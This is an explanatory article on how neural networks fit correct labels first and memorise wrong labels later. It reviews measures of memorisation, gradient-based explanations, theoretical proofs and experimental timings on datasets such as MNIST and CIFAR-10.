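# Memorisation of mislabelled training examples, and how training-only inputs can absorb it

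## Wrong labels and what it means to memorise them

Label noise means wrong labels in a machine-learning model's training data, or the process that produced them. Neural networks can fit wrong labels as well as right ones, which usually lowers their accuracy on new data. Researchers call fitting a wrong label memorisation, because the network has little to go on except the individual example. Networks usually fit correct labels first and wrong ones later. Some research builds on this by using privileged information, an extra input available only during training. One such input is the identity of the person who labelled an example, which can give the network another way to account for a wrong label. Whether this works depends on how the labels went wrong and on what counts as memorising a wrong label.

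### How a classifier learns from labels

In supervised classification, a model learns from examples to assign classes to new inputs. Each example pairs an input x, such as a photograph or a sentence, with a class from a fixed list. Each example has a true label, which is its correct class, and an observed label, which is the class given in the training set. An example is mislabelled if the two labels differ. Usually nobody knows during training which examples are mislabelled.

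A photograph of a deer might have the observed label "cat". The network computes one score per class from the photograph, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities p by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. The probabilities are positive and add up to one, and the class with the highest probability is the prediction. The network is trained to lower the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the observed label. A probability of 0.90 gives a loss of about 0.11, and 0.05 gives about 3.0. Gradient descent lowers the average loss in steps. Each step computes how the loss changes with each weight, usually on a small batch of examples, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch.

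This procedure never uses the true label. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) writes out the gradient. Each example contributes the derivative of the network's scores with respect to its weights, multiplied by the residual p − y, where y is a list with a 1 at the observed label and a 0 everywhere else. A wrong label therefore affects the gradient only through the residual.

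Suppose the network gives the deer photograph a probability of 0.90 for "deer" and 0.05 for "cat". With the correct label, the residual is −0.10 for deer and +0.05 for cat, so the example hardly moves the weights. With the label "cat", the residual becomes −0.95 for cat and +0.90 for deer. Gradient descent moves against the residual, so it raises the cat score and lowers the deer score, with a pull more than nine times as strong as with the correct label. This pull in the wrong direction grows as the network gets better at recognising deer.

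### Where wrong labels come from

Cheap labels come from web searches and from crowdsourcing, where many paid strangers each label a few items. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats human labelling as a measurement and divides its error into three parts. Some error comes from the item, since even a careful annotator can mislabel a blurred picture or an ambiguous sentence like "There is a bird in a cage that can talk". Some comes from the annotator and persists across sessions. For example, a person without medical knowledge will get a claim about vitamin D and bone fractures wrong each time. The rest is situational, as when a tired or distracted annotator marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true in one session and false in the next. Knowing who labelled an item helps predict persistent errors much more than situational ones.

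Chew and colleagues point out that for some tasks, such as judging whether a post is hateful, annotators may disagree because they hold different views, and then no single true label exists. The definition of a mislabelled example assumes there is one, so it suits classifying animals or digits better than detecting hate speech.

Many labels now come from other models, whose errors follow their own patterns. In *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3-70b label SemEval, a dataset about the semantic relationship between words, without giving it worked examples. About half of the labels were wrong. When they corrupted the same data artificially at the same rate, about 50% of the labels in every class were wrong, whereas the language model did well on some classes and badly on others. Three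 different language models also mixed up classes in similar ways, which suggests that the errors reflect real resemblances between classes.

Named-entity recognition is the task of finding and classifying names in a text. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) reports F1 scores of 60.7 to 70.8 out of 100 for language-model labels on the dataset OntoNotes. F1 combines the share of real names found with the share of marked names that are correct. On BC5CDR, a dataset with only two kinds of entity, most errors were names that the language model had missed altogether and so labelled "not a name".

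### Kinds of label noise

To control the amount and form of label noise, experimenters mostly start from clean data and corrupt the labels by rule. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026) describes the usual rules. Under uniform noise, the experimenter picks a share of the examples and gives each a random class. Under pair-flip noise, every class has one partner, so a selected 3 always becomes a 4, a selected 4 always becomes a 5, and so on round the list. Pair-flip noise imitates labelling errors between classes that people often confuse. Experimenters normally keep its rate below 50%, because above that most examples of a class would carry the partner's label.

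Uniform noise comes in two versions. In one, the experimenter draws the random label from all classes, including the true one, so with ten classes a nominal rate of 100% leaves about a tenth of the labels correct. In the other, the experimenter draws only from the wrong classes. The choice makes little difference at moderate rates but a large one at 100%, as Baygorrea and Gomes found with MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. When they drew from all ten classes, test accuracy was 10.1%, which is what guessing gives. When they drew only from the wrong classes, it fell to 0.5%. Each wrong label rules out one class, and from thousands of them the network learned which label each digit never receives.

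Uniform and pair-flip noise are both class-conditional, meaning that the chance of a particular wrong label depends only on the true class. Real errors usually depend on the input as well. For example, a blurred deer is more likely to be labelled "cat" than a sharp one. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) includes both kinds of noise in a benchmark for detecting false statements by language models. Two of its noisy label sets come from annotators who disagreed with the final label, so the errors cluster on items that people find hard. Another set flips labels at random for comparison. All three have a 15% error rate. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) creates input-dependent noise by asking a small language model to label items such as books in twelve categories, with error rates from 24.6% to 57.5%.

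The type of label noise affects what memorisation can mean. Under class-conditional noise, nothing in a photograph explains why it was mislabelled when others of its class were not, so a network that reproduces the wrong label must have memorised that example. Under input-dependent noise, the photograph's content partly explains the error, so a network may reproduce the wrong label because it has learned how annotators tend to mislabel similar photographs.

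### Networks can fit labels that mean nothing

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) made memorisation a central topic in deep learning research with *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, with a random one, then trained standard networks on it without adjusting the training settings. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.65 million weights, reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on the test set. With true labels and without the usual safeguards against overfitting, the same network reached 100% and 85.75%. Simpler designs gave similar results, and even a network with a single hidden layer fitted 99.34% of the random labels.

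On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs in a thousand classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. With two standard safeguards, dropout and weight decay, it still fitted 91.18%. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the photographs with random pixels, and the networks fitted those too. Training on random labels took longer than training on true ones, but only by a small constant factor.

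In a variant closer to ordinary label noise, Zhang and colleagues corrupted each CIFAR-10 label with a set probability, which they varied from zero to one. At every level, the networks fitted the training set perfectly, but test error rose steadily with the probability towards 90%, the error rate of random guessing. The networks learned the signal that remained in the labels and memorised the rest.

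Theorists had expected networks trained on random labels to make many errors on the training set. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) reconstructs their reasoning. If training effectively confined a network to simple functions, its performance on the training set would stay close to its performance on new data, where random labels make errors unavoidable. But the networks made almost no training errors. Training can therefore produce very complicated functions, yet networks still generalise well when the labels are natural. A perfect fit to the training set does not by itself show whether a network will generalise.

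Random labels determine what a network predicts on its training photographs, but its predictions on new photographs depend on its random starting weights. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained twenty networks on CIFAR-10 with one fixed set of random labels, varying only the starting weights. By the end, the networks agreed almost perfectly on the training photographs. On unseen photographs, they grew more confident as training went on and disagreed more and more. Across starting points, the class predicted for a given test photograph was spread evenly over the ten classes. If the networks had worked as lookup tables, giving each new photograph the label of the closest stored one, and had all measured closeness in the same way, they would have agreed on new photographs. Twenty networks trained on true labels showed little disagreement on either training or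 unseen photographs.

Attri and Guth also found that the stored cases are not independent of one another. They varied the number of training examples n from 3,125 to 50,000 and counted the epochs a network needed to fit 95% of its labels. The count was roughly a + b/n. For random labels, a was 34.7 and b was between 72,000 and 78,000, which gives about 59 epochs for the smallest set and about 36 for the largest. The network therefore needed to see each random label fewer times when it had more of them to fit, which would not happen if it stored each one separately. Attri and Guth could not identify the cause, and each point comes from a single training run.

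### Counting memorised and retained examples

When labels are partly wrong rather than wholly random, the useful quantity is how many of the mislabelled examples the network has memorised. The memorised fraction M(t) is the share of mislabelled training examples for which the network predicts the observed (wrong) label at epoch t. The retained fraction R(t) is the share for which it predicts the true label. The remainder, 1 − M(t) − R(t), is the share for which it predicts some other class. In one setting of Baygorrea and Gomes, with 80% uniform noise, this remainder reached 36% around epoch 16 and had fallen to 3% by epoch 200.

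M has a flaw at the low end. A network that makes ordinary mistakes will sometimes predict the wrong observed label by coincidence. Baygorrea and Gomes therefore compute a chance level. For each mislabelled example, they take all training examples of the same true class, whether correctly labelled or not, and find what share of them the network assigns to this example's observed label. The average of these shares over the mislabelled examples is the chance level, the value M would have if the predictions had nothing to do with which examples were mislabelled. The corrected version is

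corrected M = (M − chance level) / (1 − chance level),

which is zero at chance and one when the network has memorised every wrong label.

Imagine 1,000 training examples in ten classes of 100. In each class, 20 examples carry the label of the next class, so 200 are mislabelled. Early in training, the network puts 10 of the 100 examples in each class into the next class, regardless of their labels. Later, it has fitted 15 of the 20 wrong labels in each class, and it also puts one of the 80 correctly labelled examples into the next class.

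| Stage | Observed label predicted | True label predicted | Another class predicted | M | R | Chance level | Corrected M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20 | 170 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Late | 150 | 40 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.70 |

Late in training, the chance level is 0.16 because the network assigns 16 of the 100 examples in each class to the next class, 15 of them mislabelled and one correctly labelled. Without the correction, the network early in training would seem to have memorised a tenth of the wrong labels, although it has memorised none.

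M measures whether a network has fitted a wrong label, not how readily it did so. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran, 2022) also measures memorisation as accuracy on the mislabelled subset. It reports a small test in which two networks of the same design were trained further on a single picture of a deer labelled "cat". The network that had previously learned from clean CIFAR-10 labels, and scored 95.36% on the test set, needed 99 steps to fit the wrong label. The other had learned from labels with 50% noise and scored 58.35%, and it needed only two steps. M is the same for both networks once they have fitted the label.

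### Two other senses of memorising

A different definition asks what would have happened without the example. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, score a training example by the probability that the network predicts its observed label after training on the full set, minus the same probability after training on the set with that example removed:

mem(i) = Pr[prediction for x_i is y_i, training with example i] − Pr[prediction for x_i is y_i, training without example i].

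The probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as the starting weights. A typical photograph of a bee scores near zero, because the network can learn to label it correctly from the other bee photographs. A score near one means that the network predicts the label only because it trained on that example, so it has memorised the example in the counterfactual sense.

Estimating the score directly for every example in a set of 50,000, with a standard deviation below 0.1, would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared the networks trained with a given example to those trained without it. Each network therefore contributes to the estimate for every example. For ImageNet they used 2,000 networks. The examples that scored near one were atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabelled.

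The atypical examples matter because many of them have correct labels. In earlier theoretical work, Feldman argued that natural data have a long tail of rare subtypes, each with only an example or two in the training set. A network cannot infer the label of a subtype's only example from the rest of the data, so it can get that label right only by memorising it. The network cannot distinguish such an example from a mislabelled one. On ImageNet, Feldman and Zhang estimated memorisation scores of 0.3 or more for about 32% of the training examples. Removing those examples reduced test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 for removing the same number at random.

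In CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, they found 1,015 pairs in which memorising one training photograph markedly improved the prediction for one test photograph of the same class. Retraining without the training photographs in those pairs lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Part of that drop is an artefact, because the strongest pairs were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. In more than 80% of the pairs, however, the effect was weaker, and most of these were different photographs that looked very alike.

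So fitting a rare, correctly labelled example is memorisation in the counterfactual sense, and it helps accuracy. M counts only mislabelled examples, so it excludes this case. A technique that suppresses memorisation in general cannot distinguish rare, correctly labelled examples from mislabelled ones, and Feldman and Zhang expect it to hurt accuracy most on under-represented groups.

The two definitions can also disagree about a mislabelled example. Baygorrea and Gomes trained a small network on MNIST with 40% pair-flip noise. After one epoch M was 0.210, so about a fifth of the wrong labels counted as memorised, but the chance level was 0.194. Four in ten of the 3s carried the label 4, and the network had begun to call some 3s a 4 whether or not they were mislabelled. A 3 labelled "4" that the network calls a 4 at this stage is memorised according to M. Baygorrea and Gomes did not compute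 counterfactual scores, but the definition implies a score near zero for this example, since removing one image out of 60,000 would hardly weaken a tendency that thousands of others support.

Memorisation appears to start several epochs later here when measured by the corrected M, which passed 10% after 6.9 epochs on average, compared with 1.8 for M. The correction changes little later in training under uniform noise at rates up to 80%, where the chance level after one epoch was at most 0.021.

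### An information measure of memorisation

In the same study, Baygorrea and Gomes propose a measure that needs no correction for chance. It is the share of the uncertainty about an example's observed label, given its true class, that the network's prediction removes. The formula is I(prediction; observed label | true label) / H(observed label | true label), where H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, and I is mutual information, the amount by which one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If predictions depend on the true class but are unrelated to which examples were mislabelled, the measure is zero, apart from a small upward bias in finite samples. In the 40% pair-flip case it was 0.003 after one epoch, while M was 0.210.

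The information measure also detects influence that M misses. Imagine a network that predicts every correctly labelled example correctly, but answers "dog" for each deer labelled "cat", "frog" for each deer labelled "dog", and so on, with a different wrong answer for each wrong label. Its prediction never equals the wrong observed label, so M is 0. But the true class and the prediction together determine the observed label exactly, so the information measure is 1. Real networks are unlikely to do this, but the example shows that a low M does not limit how high the information measure can be. However, as M and the accuracy on correctly labelled examples both approach 1, the information measure must also approach 1.

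In the runs with 20% to 80% uniform noise, the measure rose almost in step with M, with a median rank correlation of 0.993. At the end of training under uniform noise, it was between 0.86 and 0.94 on the training set and between 0.014 and 0.031 on test images with freshly drawn wrong labels. Baygorrea and Gomes concede that the accuracies on correctly labelled and mislabelled examples already imply most of its value, and that the corrected M fixes most of the same problems. Their evidence comes from one small architecture, two simple image sets and synthetic noise. Under input-dependent noise, a positive value could also reflect a learnable pattern in the errors. Like M and R, the measure requires the true labels, which experimenters have because they corrupted clean data themselves.

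## Why correct labels are usually learned first

Training usually has an early-learning phase, when R is high and M is low, followed by a memorisation phase, when R falls and M rises. The usual explanation is that the effects of correct and wrong labels on the weights add up differently during gradient descent.

### The argument from gradients

A wrong label affects the gradient only through the residual. The argument that correct labels come first builds on this and has four premises.

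Among examples of the same class, the true label is the most common one. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (Pan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) requires only that examples carry their true label more often than any other single label, even if most are mislabelled. With ten classes and 80% uniform noise, a fifth of deer photographs are labelled "deer", while each wrong label appears on only about 9%.

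Examples of one class share features. If two photographs have similar features, changing the weights to raise the "deer" score for one also raises it for the other, so the two examples reinforce each other during training. Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin (2023), in *On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks*, proved a version of this for untrained two-layer networks of infinite width. They compared the angle between two inputs with the angle between the network's derivatives with respect to its weights at those inputs. In a linear network the two angles are equal. In a network with ReLU units, which turn negative values into zero and leave positive ones unchanged, the angle between the derivatives grows with the angle between the inputs, from zero for inputs in the same direction to about 81 degrees for inputs at right angles. Networks with two, three and five layers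 of 512 units showed the same or a similar relation. The proof covers similar inputs, and applying it to examples of the same class assumes that those examples are similar.

An untrained network gives each of C classes a probability of about 1/C, whatever the example, so the residual is about −(1 − 1/C) for the observed label and 1/C for every other class, whether the observed label is right or wrong. A mislabelled deer therefore affects the first updates about as strongly as a correctly labelled one. Correct labels have more effect overall because there are more of them and they move the weights in the same direction.

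As the network fits the correctly labelled deer, their residuals shrink and they hardly affect the weights. The mislabelled deer affect the weights more than before and eventually supply most of the gradient, so the network begins to fit them.

These premises usually hold, but the order can reverse. For example, *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports a reversal when every step uses the whole training set.

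### A worked example

Suppose a problem has two classes, A and B, and the training set contains 100 images of class A, 70 labelled A and 30 labelled B. If the network at first uses only the features that these images share, it gives all of them the same probability of A, p(A). Each image labelled A then pushes the network towards A with strength 1 − p(A), and each image labelled B pushes it towards B with strength p(A).

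| p(A) | Push towards A from 70 images | Push towards B from 30 images | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70 × 0.5 = 35 | 30 × 0.5 = 15 | 20 towards A |
| 0.6 | 70 × 0.4 = 28 | 30 × 0.6 = 18 | 10 towards A |
| 0.7 | 70 × 0.3 = 21 | 30 × 0.7 = 21 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 70 × 0.2 = 14 | 30 × 0.8 = 24 | 10 towards B |

With 100 correct labels, the net push at p(A) = 0.5 would be 50. The wrong labels reduce it to 20, so they slow learning without changing its direction.

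At p(A) = 0.7 the pushes balance. The network now predicts A for all 100 images, including the thirty labelled B, so for this class R is 1 and M is 0. A network that could use only the shared features would stay there. Its average loss would be about 0.61, not far below the 0.69 from guessing. A more flexible network can lower the loss much further by telling the images apart.

Each image also has peculiarities, such as an odd background or an unusual pose. At the start, each mislabelled image pushes on its peculiarities with a strength of only 0.5, while the net push on the shared features is 20. At the balance point, the net push on the shared features is zero, but each mislabelled image now pushes on its peculiarities with a strength of 0.7, and each correctly labelled one with 0.3. The network learns to connect B with the odd background of one mislabelled image and the pose of another.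 When p(A) for such an image drops below 0.5, the prediction changes to B and the image moves from the retained fraction to the memorised one.

The same arithmetic works for any number of classes. For n images that share one set of predictions, the net push on the score of class k is n times the difference between the share of images labelled k and the predicted probability of k. With ten classes and 40% uniform noise, 60% of the images of a class carry the true label and about 4.4% carry each wrong one. If all the predicted probabilities start at 0.1, 100 such images push the true class's score up by 100 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 50 and each wrong class's score down by about 5.6. Training therefore lowers the score of every wrong class at first, because each wrong label's share is below the starting probability.

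With 40% pair-flip noise, all the wrong labels go to one partner class, so the upward push on that class is 100 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 30. The push on the true class is stronger, but the network learns both at once. This fits Baygorrea and Gomes's finding that a network trained with this kind of noise soon classified some 3s as 4s, whether or not they were mislabelled.

Real networks learn some shared features and some peculiarities of individual examples from the first step, so the two are not separated as neatly as this. Mathematical proofs therefore have to show that the shared features grow faster.

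### A proof for a linear model

Liu and colleagues proved in 2020 that both phases occur in a linear classifier. Their data come from two classes in p dimensions. Each example is a fixed vector v of length 1 for one class, or −v for the other, plus random Gaussian variation with standard deviation σ in every dimension. The ideal classifier uses only the direction v. The task is still hard because the class centres are 2 apart, while a typical example lies about σ√p from its centre, which is far more than 2 in high dimensions. Nearly all of an example's length therefore comes from its own random variation, which corresponds to the peculiarities in the worked example.

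Each of the n training examples has its true label with probability 1 − Δ. Otherwise, its label is drawn at random from the two classes and is right half the time, so the expected share of mislabelled examples is Δ/2. Liu and colleagues train the classifier by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss with step size η.

Their theorem holds for any Δ between 0 and 1. It requires that σ is below some constant that depends on Δ, and that the ratio p/n lies between 1 − Δ/2 and 1. With 1,000 examples and Δ = 0.4, about 200 examples are mislabelled and the dimension must lie between 800 and 1,000. As n and p grow, the probability approaches one that there is a step T, at least proportional to 1/η, for which three things are true:

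- **Early learning succeeds.** Before step T, the direction in which gradient descent moves the weights is well correlated with v. At step T the classifier is more accurate on the mislabelled examples, judged by their true labels, than it was at the start.
- **The gradients of correct examples fade.** Between the start and step T, the residuals of correctly labelled examples shrink and those of mislabelled examples grow.
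- **Memorisation follows.** As training continues without end, the classifier comes to predict every wrong observed label.

In the formal version, R is at most 0.5001 at the start and above 0.9999 at step T. The correlation between the update and v is at least 1/6 throughout, whereas a random direction in high dimensions would have a correlation with v near zero.

The proof follows the gradient argument closely. At first all residuals are similar in size, so the gradient points roughly along the average of the examples, each multiplied by the sign of its label. The random variation in this average mostly cancels, leaving v. The gradient then turns towards directions perpendicular to v. The lower limit on p/n ensures that there are enough of these directions by requiring the dimension to exceed the expected number of correctly labelled examples. Under that condition, a flat boundary can almost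 certainly separate the examples exactly by their observed labels, and gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss finds such a boundary when one exists.

The theorem therefore shows that high-dimensional data, random label errors and gradient descent are enough to produce the two phases, without depth or any special property of neural networks. But it gives no time by which the classifier will have memorised the wrong labels, because that part of the result holds only in the limit of infinite training. It also covers only data with two round clusters and label errors unrelated to the input.

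The result applies to deep networks only by analogy. The residual enters their gradient in the same way, but in the linear model it multiplies the input, which never changes, while in a deep network it multiplies a derivative that changes as the network learns. Liu and colleagues list extending the result from linear to nonlinear models as an open problem. They show by simulation that the linear model behaves like a deep network, using 50 examples in 100 dimensions with 40% of the labels flipped. In this simulation p/n is 2, which is outside the range of the theorem, so the two phases also occur under conditions the proof does not cover.

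### Wide networks and clean-priority learning

Three years later, Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin analysed the tendency of neural networks to learn clean patterns first, which they called clean-priority learning. Earlier researchers had conjectured this tendency because accuracy on held-out data peaked before the networks fitted their training sets well. A previous proof for two-layer networks had assumed that each mislabelled example had several correctly labelled ones at practically the same point, which is rare in real data sets.

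Their analysis starts with two-class problems, where changing an example's label reverses the sign of its residual and therefore of its gradient. Mislabelled and correctly labelled examples of one class come from the same distribution of inputs, so their summed gradients point in opposite directions. At the start of training, the sum for the correctly labelled examples is (1 − δ)/δ times as large as the sum for the mislabelled ones, where δ is the share of mislabelled examples. With C classes the ratio is about (C − 1)(1 − δ)/δ, because an untrained network gives the true class a probability of only 1/C, so the gradient from a mislabelled example lowers that probability only weakly. When 40% of the labels are wrong, the ratio is 1.5 for two classes and 13.5 for ten.

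They then assume that this opposition lasts for a while, so that for each class, the summed gradient of the mislabelled examples equals −α times the summed gradient of the correct ones, where α is between 0 and 1 and may change from step to step. Under this assumption, each step of gradient descent is the same as a step on perfectly labelled data with the step size multiplied by (1 − α)/(1 + α). In the worked example, α starts at 30/70, which gives a factor of 0.4, the ratio of a push of 20 to a push of 50.

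Two theorems follow. If the step size is small enough, every step lowers the loss on the correctly labelled examples and raises it on the mislabelled ones. If the network is also infinitely wide, α grows with every step, so the correct examples steadily lose their lead.

The assumption is plausible for very wide networks, because the derivative of the score barely changes during training. But assuming exact opposition leaves out the peculiarities of individual examples, which a network needs to fit a wrong label while keeping the right ones. The theorems explain why early learning works and why it ends, but Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin rely on experiments for the memorisation that follows.

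In one of these, a fully connected network learned to tell the digits 7 and 9 apart in MNIST with 40% of the labels wrong. The ratio of the two summed gradients began near 1.5, as the formula predicts, and fell to about 1 by the point of lowest test error. Over the same period, the network's error on mislabelled examples, measured against their observed labels, rose from 50% towards 100%. It then began to fall as the network fitted the wrong labels. The ratio also fell steadily until the point of lowest test error in a convolutional network trained on all of MNIST with 30% noise, and in a residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise.

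### Networks that learn features

A network whose derivatives barely change is not learning new features, and learning features is a large part of what makes deep networks useful. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore analysed a small convolutional network outside this regime in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*. The network has two layers, and they trained only the first, using gradient descent on a two-class problem.

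Each input in their model consists of two patches. One patch contains the signal, a fixed vector μ for one class and −μ for the other. The other patch is a random vector that differs from example to example and is unrelated to the class. The observed label is wrong with a fixed probability below one half, which may differ between the two classes.

Han and colleagues split the network's weights into a signal part with strength γ and a part for each training example's random patch, with its own strength ρ. For a correctly labelled example, the score for the observed label, averaged over the network's units, is roughly γ + ρ, because the signal and the random patch both support that label. For a mislabelled example, it is roughly ρ − γ, because the signal supports the true class instead. The network has therefore memorised a wrong label once that example's ρ exceeds γ.

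Their theorems describe two stages:

- **Stage I.** At some step, γ is larger than ρ for every example. The network classifies all correctly labelled examples correctly and assigns every mislabelled example to its true class. If training stops there, the test error is at most exp(−d/(C′n)) for some constant C′, where d is the size of a patch. This is tiny, because the theorems require d to be at least of the order of n².
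- **Stage II.** When the training loss has become small, ρ exceeds γ for a constant fraction of the mislabelled examples, and the network predicts their wrong labels. The test error is then at least half the smaller of the two flipping probabilities.

The transition again comes from the residuals. In Stage I they are all similar in size, and the signal grows slightly faster than any random part because many examples share it. In Stage II, mislabelled examples can have larger residuals than correctly labelled ones, and the signal strength γ may shrink for a time.

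The result depends on the network learning signal and random patches at comparable rates, which Han and colleagues ensure by fixing the product of the number of examples and the squared signal-to-noise ratio at a constant order. The guaranteed damage in Stage II also depends on how they build the test set. Each test input contains a random patch from a training example, with some fresh variation added, to imitate misleading features that recur in real data. The network can therefore misclassify an input whose patch comes from a memorised example. If test inputs had entirely new random patches, this argument would not apply.

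Han and colleagues tested the account by training a VGG network, a standard convolutional design, to distinguish airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels flipped. Accuracy on the mislabelled examples, measured against the flipped labels, dropped at first and then climbed to 100%. They also applied SHAP, a method that estimates how much each pixel contributed to a prediction, to mislabelled photographs. At epochs 1 and 41 the important pixels traced wings and car outlines, and at epochs 81 and 121 they were scattered over the background. A handful of pictures is weak evidence, but the change matches the theory's prediction that the network learns the signal first and the peculiarities of individual examples later. Han and colleagues say that their analysis covers only random label errors, and that they do not know whether the two stages persist in deeper networks with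 components such as residual connections.

### The two phases in experiments

The best-known curves come from Liu and colleagues, who trained the 34-layer network ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. They plotted R, M and the remainder during training. The network first learned to predict the true label for many of the mislabelled examples, and later memorised the wrong labels. They also plotted the residual's component for the true class. Correctly labelled examples dominated it during early learning and mislabelled ones afterwards, as in the linear model. Liu and colleagues used this pattern to design early-learning regularisation, a penalty that keeps the network's predictions close to its early ones.

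Baygorrea and Gomes give exact timings for a network with two hidden layers of 512 units, trained on MNIST for 200 epochs with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight. They drew the wrong labels evenly from the nine incorrect classes. The table gives averages over ten random seeds for each setting.

| Share of wrong labels | R at epoch 5 | Epoch when M reaches 10% | Epoch when M reaches 50% | Epoch when M reaches 90% | Epoch of best test accuracy | Best test accuracy | Final test accuracy |
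|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.963 | 11.0 | 18.2 | 44.2 | 5.6 | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 0.957 | 12.0 | 20.1 | 44.5 | 4.9 | 96.5% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 0.938 | 11.8 | 20.9 | 49.8 | 4.1 | 94.8% | 43.0% |
| 80% | 0.828 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 71.8 | 3.1 | 86.3% | 20.0% |

At epoch 5, M was at most 0.03 at every noise level. Training accuracy against the observed labels was 79.0%, 59.1%, 39.3% and 20.0%, almost exactly the share of correct labels in each case. The network had fitted nearly all the correct labels and almost none of the wrong ones.

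R at epoch 5 falls as the noise rises, which fits the arithmetic of the worked example. With 20% uniform noise, the initial net push towards the true class is 70 for every 100 images. With 80% noise it is still towards the true class but only 10, so differences between individual images matter more.

Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, well before M reached 10%. The peak came earlier when more labels were wrong, including on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, and with every variant of the training procedure that Baygorrea and Gomes tried. Memorisation was gradual, with M taking about 7 to 13 epochs to rise from 10% to 50% and another 24 to 49 to reach 90%. No network trained on noisy labels with the standard procedure fitted 99.9% of its labels within 200 epochs. With ordinary stochastic gradient descent they all did, at a median of 113 to 122 epochs depending on the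 noise level, compared with 18 epochs for clean labels. The exact epochs may not carry over to larger networks or harder images.

All the proofs and both of these experiments use errors unrelated to the input. Pan and colleagues tested the gradient argument on human errors instead. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10N-Worst, a version of CIFAR-10 labelled by crowd workers, in which 40.21% of the labels are wrong. For a random subset of the images, they calculated the gradient that each possible label would produce and measured how well it aligned with the actual gradient of each training batch. The better the alignment, the faster a training step raises the probability of that label.

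Early in training, the true label had the best alignment for both correctly labelled and mislabelled images. The observed label overtook it on the mislabelled images only later. This supports the argument in the case of label errors that depend on the input, at least when the true label remains the most common one. However, alignment measures only how fast a label's probability rises. For difficult images, the true label's probability may rise faster than any other and still stay low for many epochs.

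The evidence that networks learn correct labels first is stronger than the evidence that test accuracy must fall afterwards. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks of several designs and sizes on 7,000 CIFAR-10 images: 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels, and 1,400 automobiles labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. As small or shallow networks fitted the automobiles, their error on new cats and dogs eventually rose, as the theories above predict. In larger and deeper convolutional networks it hardly rose, and the best test performance came after the network had fitted every random label. The result was similar when they gave the random labels to cats and dogs instead.

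Boncoraglio and Zdeborová point out that existing theory for shallow networks, including the analysis by Han and colleagues, does not account for this. They show mathematically that it is possible in a simpler model, a kernel method, which predicts a label from a fixed measure of similarity to the training examples. The linear part of the similarity measure captures the rule that the examples share, and the rest lets the method fit individual labels. If the two parts are in the right proportion, the method reaches its lowest test error only when it has fitted all the labels, including the random ones, and stopping early with any of the similarity measures they consider does no better. In other proportions, either the method has to stop early to reach its lowest error, or training to the end is best for that similarity measure but gives a higher error than another measure would. How a deep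 network might reach a favourable balance through training is still unknown.

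## When wrong labels are learned early

According to the gradient argument, a network fits correct labels first if the argument's premises hold. In most image data, they hold for most examples but not all. In a few tasks, one of the premises fails for every example.

### Wrong labels that agree with one another

The argument holds only if the true label is the most common one in its class. This fails under pair-flip noise at rates above 50%. With ten classes and a rate of 60%, the initial push for every 100 images would be 100 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 50 on the partner's score and only 30 on the true class's, so the network would learn the wrong label first.

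Baygorrea and Gomes's results are more complicated at pair-flip rates below 50%. The table gives averages over ten runs on MNIST. Under pair-flip noise, the chance level is the share of each class that the network assigns to its partner class. Under uniform noise, it is the average share assigned to each wrong class.

| Noise | Chance level after one epoch | Epoch when corrected M reaches 10% | Epoch when corrected M reaches 50% |
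|---|---|---|---|
| Pair-flip, 10% | 0.006 | 9.7 | 18.7 |
| Pair-flip, 20% | 0.009 | 9.8 | 18.3 |
| Pair-flip, 30% | 0.036 | 9.0 | 18.4 |
| Pair-flip, 40% | 0.194 | 6.9 | 17.4 |
| Uniform, 40% | 0.006 | 12.0 | 20.2 |

At 40% noise, the network puts about a fifth of each class into the partner class after one epoch. Uniform noise at 80% causes about as many early mistakes, with about 2.1% of images going into each of the nine wrong classes by chance, or 19% in total. Because those mistakes are spread over nine classes, few of them match the image's assigned label.

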